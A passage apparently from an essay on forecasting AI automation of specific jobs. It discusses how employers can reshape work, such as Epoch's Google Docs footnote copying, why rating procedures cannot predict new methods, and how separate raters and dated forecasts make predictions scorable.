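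Employers can also change a job to make it easier to automate. Much of the copying that ChatGPT's agent failed at is needed only because Epoch drafts in Google Docs, whose footnotes don't carry over to Substack. If Epoch wrote in a format that both websites accept, a short ordinary program could do most of the work, and the forecast for that part would no longer matter.

The procedure can't be used to predict new methods. Someone who carefully rated mathematics in 1990 would have found every feature in place and might have predicted success within a few years, but it took more than thirty. This is the best reason to give ranges instead of single dates, and to widen them when no current method has made progress on a similar task.

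Two people can rate the same task differently. One could reasonably call model-serving code checkable because tests exist, while another could call it uncheckable because the faults that matter appear only with thousands of users. Having two people rate a job separately, before they see the latest benchmark results, would reveal such disagreements with little effort. Writing down the dates and the standard of success also makes it possible to score the forecast. Ho did both in February. His first deadline is the end of this month, and he gave AI at most a 10% chance on each task by then.
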